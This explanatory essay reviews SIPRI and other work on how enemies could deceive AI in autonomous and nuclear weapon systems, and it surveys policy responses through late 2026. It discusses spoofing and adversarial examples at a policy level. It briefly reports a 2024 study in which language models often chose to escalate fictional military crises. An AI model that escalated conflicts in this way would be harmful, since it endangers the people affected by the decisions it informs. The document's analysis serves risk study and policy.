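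In their 2025 paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examine AI outside nuclear weapon systems. They repeat the earlier concerns about speed, equipment shared by conventional and nuclear forces, and fear of losing the ability to strike back. They also warn that attacks could steal a learning system's data, disable it, or compromise its integrity, which could cause critical errors in threat assessment. But deception gets only a short passage, as it did in 2019. Their two detailed cases are software that advises commanders, where the danger comes mainly from excessive trust and haste, and autonomous weapons that could threaten nuclear forces, where it comes mainly from fear of a disarming attack.

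The paper's main change is that it considers advisory software, including large language models. It cites Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation risks from language models in military and diplomatic decision-making* (2024), in which such models often chose to escalate fictional crises. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result may not apply to current ones. Chernavskikh and Palayer also argue that software is better at predicting where a missile will land than at inferring an opponent's intentions. If they are right, software may be especially poor at recognising a bluff.

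Military use of AI also advanced faster than SIPRI expected. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues thought the latest advances would not become military capabilities for "many years, if not decades". Five years later, Chernavskikh and Palayer reported that Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer don't connect this with spoofing, but false navigation signals could now send a drone off course and cause it to hit a bomber base or early-warning radar by accident. They expect large and varied nuclear arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, and smaller ones to become more vulnerable.

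Other SIPRI publications also emphasise error more than deception. In *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Chernavskikh lists unreliable output as one of the factors that could slow the adoption of AI in nuclear forces. According to the Northeast Herald, SIPRI's 2025 Yearbook warned that AI raises the risk of nuclear war through miscommunication, misunderstanding or technical accident.

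### The lack of a known case

A sceptic can object that no known nuclear crisis began with an adversarial attack on AI. SIPRI's own press release on the 2020 report, which Transcend reposted, quotes the view that AI technologies are "enablers" and unlikely to be the trigger for nuclear weapon use.

The lack of recorded accidents is only weak evidence that the risk is small, because nuclear crises are few, machine learning has only recently entered military systems, and governments keep their failures secret. It is not evidence that the risk is large, either. The many false alarms that officers have caught are more informative, because they suggest that existing checks work well against random faults. But a capable opponent would try to affect two independent sensors in the same way at the same moment, which random faults rarely do.

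## What did the authors recommend, and who would go further or less far?

Because an enemy could deceive autonomous weapons, the three main SIPRI publications recommend testing them thoroughly, keeping people in control and leaving machine learning out of the most critical nuclear systems. None recommends banning the weapons for this reason. Many campaigners and governments, by contrast, want a treaty, while the US Department of Defense relies on its own rules for testing and human judgement.

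Some measures make deception less likely, while others only limit the harm after it has worked. Most of SIPRI's proposals limit the harm.

### The 2017 advice to diplomats

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended their study with eight recommendations on what diplomats should discuss at the CCW talks, none of which mentions spoofing. One was to study how autonomy changes human control instead of concentrating on "full" autonomy, since people will always control a weapon's freedom of action at some level. Human control can limit the harm from a deception, but it doesn't make the sensors harder to fool.

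Another recommendation, to clarify what machine learning can do, could make deception less likely. The two authors wanted diplomats to look closely at the use of neural networks to train target recognition software. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and they argued that reviewers can't do this without understanding how the software behaves. A reviewer who knew about adversarial examples might reject a vulnerable weapon before it entered service.

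Boulanin and Verbruggen also suggested learning from the makers of aircraft, cars and medical robots, who already test automation that could kill people if it failed. These industries mostly guard against faults and accidents rather than deliberate attacks, so their methods would only partly help.

### Reducing the danger of nuclear war

Several contributors to Boulanin's 2019 volume argue that AI mostly worsens nuclear dangers that already existed, so the old remedies still apply. Frank Sauer recommends lower alert levels and promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Both measures would limit the consequences of deception, and lower alert levels would also give leaders more time to examine the signals they receive.

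A no-first-use promise makes it less likely that a clash caused by a spoofed drone will end in a nuclear strike. It helps less against a faked nuclear attack, because a government that believes missiles are on their way would regard its own launch as retaliation. Lower alert levels help more in that case. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues wrote that China, India and Pakistan reportedly stored their warheads apart from their missiles and would need at least a few days to launch. By then, the government would know that a report of incoming missiles was false, because nothing would have exploded. Russia and the United States kept their weapons on high alert, and Boulanin and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect either to change this soon.

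Transparency would also mainly limit the consequences. Jean-Marc Rickli wants nuclear powers to explain their AI capabilities clearly. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that states publish their policies on military AI, name officials whom other governments can contact, and announce harmless activities such as seabed exploration. A navy that knew about a neighbour's seabed survey would be less likely to mistake a stray underwater drone for an attack. But too much openness could help an adversary fool a state's sensors, so states would have to explain their policies without revealing what those sensors are set to detect.

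Anja Kaspersen and Chris King propose agreements not to interfere with command and control, which would reduce attempts at deception if states kept to them. Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae want states to refrain from cyber operations against all nuclear weapon systems and their personnel. They argue that even rivals would benefit, since the United States could lose the most if Russia's nuclear command system malfunctioned. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because these operations are secret and victims often can't identify the attacker. For the same reason, Avin and Amadae oppose threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, as the United States did in its 2018 policy.

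### What a state can do alone

Avin and Amadae also list precautions that a nuclear-armed state can take without anyone else's agreement. Their table covers eight targets, including public opinion, and has separate columns for protection in peacetime, detection of probing and response to an attack. Four of the targets matter most for deception:

| Target | Protection in peacetime | Response to an attack |
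|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decision procedures | Strict protocols, secure communication, more time to decide; no autonomy or machine learning | Quarantine the system, identify the attacker, evaluate and counter the attack |
| Nuclear command, control and communications | Backup systems, isolation from other systems, formal verification; no autonomy or machine learning | Quarantine the system, use backups, buy time |
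| Nuclear intelligence and surveillance | Redundant sensors that measure different phenomena, combined intelligence; no autonomy or machine learning | Quarantine and disconnect the system, use backups |
| Conventional intelligence and surveillance | Cost–benefit analysis and risk assessment; treat as nuclear if nuclear forces share the system | The same as for nuclear surveillance |

Redundant sensors are the protective measure that addresses spoofing most directly. Leaving out machine learning removes the danger of adversarial examples, but decoys and counterfeit signals can fool ordinary software too. The responses only limit the harm, and they can't begin until someone notices the attack. Avin and Amadae do allow machine learning in some monitoring, such as watching conventional surveillance systems and infrastructure for signs of interference.

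Boulanin and colleagues are less strict. They would keep machine learning out of the most critical parts of nuclear forces, especially command and control, "until reliable methods of testing and evaluation" exist. They advise against adopting it too soon for early warning. They also want governments to pay for research on testing, cybersecurity and the detection of fakes, and suggest that rival states collaborate on some of the testing research. This research could make deception less likely, while their other measures, such as training operators and keeping a human link between warning and launch systems, mainly limit its effects.

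### Is vulnerability a reason for a ban?

In their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues recommend only that states prevent the "immature adoption" of machine learning in nuclear weapon systems. Their argument, taken literally, would rule it out in every weapon. They write that learned algorithms are opaque, which makes them potentially unpredictable and open to adversarial attack, "and hence unsafe to use in life-critical systems such as weapon systems".

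The authors consider an international ban on fully automated nuclear command and control. Everyone at their workshops seemed uncomfortable with such automation, because it would be morally wrong and would greatly increase the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. Neither reason is specifically about enemy deception. The authors add that inspectors would have to read the system's code to verify a ban, which a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to allow.

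Avin and Amadae would exclude systems for being vulnerable, but only from nuclear forces and the systems that support them. Each state would enforce the exclusion through its own purchasing rules. None of the three publications argues that an enemy's ability to deceive autonomous weapons justifies a general ban on them.

### Campaigners and the Pentagon

Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, wants a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed the Pentagon's policy and called it "an inadequate response to the serious ethical, legal, accountability, and security concerns". Campaigners often include hacking among the security dangers, but their case doesn't depend on it, because someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person would also object to a weapon that nobody could fool.

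The International Committee of the Red Cross took an intermediate position in 2021. It called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to target people. It called for limits on the rest. A weapon that is easy to deceive could fall under the first ban if this made its effects too unpredictable.

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive treats deception as one of many possible causes of failure. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the original version, which lists "jamming, spoofing, decoys" alongside other enemy countermeasures.

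The directive requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) adds that those who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. But the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a statement quoted by Breaking Defense at the time of the revision. Michael Horowitz, who had warned about spoofed nuclear drones in SIPRI's 2019 volume, had by then joined the Pentagon. He told Breaking Defense in 2022 that the directive's fundamental approach "remains sound".

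AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that people must be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. This helps only if they can see that something is wrong, and a well-spoofed weapon may appear to be working normally.

### Who has to prove what

On paper, the directive demands a lot of the armed forces, who must show that a weapon will work as intended against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their methods in response to it. The Pentagon and SIPRI's authors therefore largely agree on what needs to be shown, but they disagree about whether anyone can show it before the weapon is used, at least for machine learning. Boulanin and colleagues thought in 2020 that there was no reliable method for doing so.

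The best available evidence comes from a "red team", specialists who play the enemy and try to defeat the weapon. If they fail, that is a good sign, but a real enemy may have more time or may capture one of the weapons and experiment on it.

If testing can't settle the matter, the dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof. A defence ministry can argue that every weapon carries some risk, which it need only keep acceptably low. A campaigner can reply that nobody knows how low the risk is, because it depends on tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet. SIPRI's authors put the burden on those who want to use machine learning in nuclear forces, and leave the question more open for conventional weapons. The difference in stakes supports this, since an air force can withdraw a drone after a few bad strikes, but a single mistake in nuclear command could be catastrophic.

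### People and older weapons

One objection is that people and older weapons are easy to deceive too. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Yugoslav forces drew bombs onto dummy tanks. People also make terrible mistakes without being deceived. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls one by American Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, yet still argues for human judgement. If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than a tired soldier, banning it because it is sometimes fooled could lead to more deaths.

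However, the risk also depends on how many mistakes happen at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a decoy has a 5% chance of fooling each of 100 pilots, who judge independently. On average it fools five, and there is practically no chance that it fools fifty. Now suppose that 100 drones run the same program, and the decoy has a 5% chance of working on that program. The average is still five, but there is a 1-in-20 chance that all 100 drones attack the wrong target. The difference would be smaller in practice, because pilots share training and drones see a decoy from different angles. Even so, identical software makes a very large failure more likely, and a large failure is more likely than a small one to start a war.

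A second objection is that armed forces already have reason to avoid weapons that are easy to fool, since such weapons lose battles. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that military personnel often distrust autonomous systems, and considered this a major obstacle to adoption. They also noted that armed forces can rarely use civilian technology unchanged, partly because it has to withstand deception by an intelligent enemy. Boulanin adds that nuclear forces have historically been slow to adopt new technology.

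Contributors to his 2019 volume reply that competition may overcome this caution. Page Stoutland warns that the likely gains in performance "may prove irresistible", and Boulanin reports a shared concern that some states will lower their safety and reliability standards to keep their lead. This is a prediction, and competition could also encourage caution if rivals learned to exploit careless designs. But a government can see a rival's new weapons at once and may learn about a weakness only in wartime. A military also has less reason to worry about harm that falls mainly on others, such as civilians or neighbouring countries.

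### The rules in late 2026

On 21 November 2026, the CCW talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

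In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, described the update as still pending in late July. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

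The CCW doesn't cover nuclear weapons, and governments have made only political commitments to keep them under human control. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

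The 2022 promise is more relevant to spoofing because "informing" a decision includes what warning systems do. Neither statement covers the conventional drones that SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer discussed in 2025, or sets a standard for the information that leaders receive.
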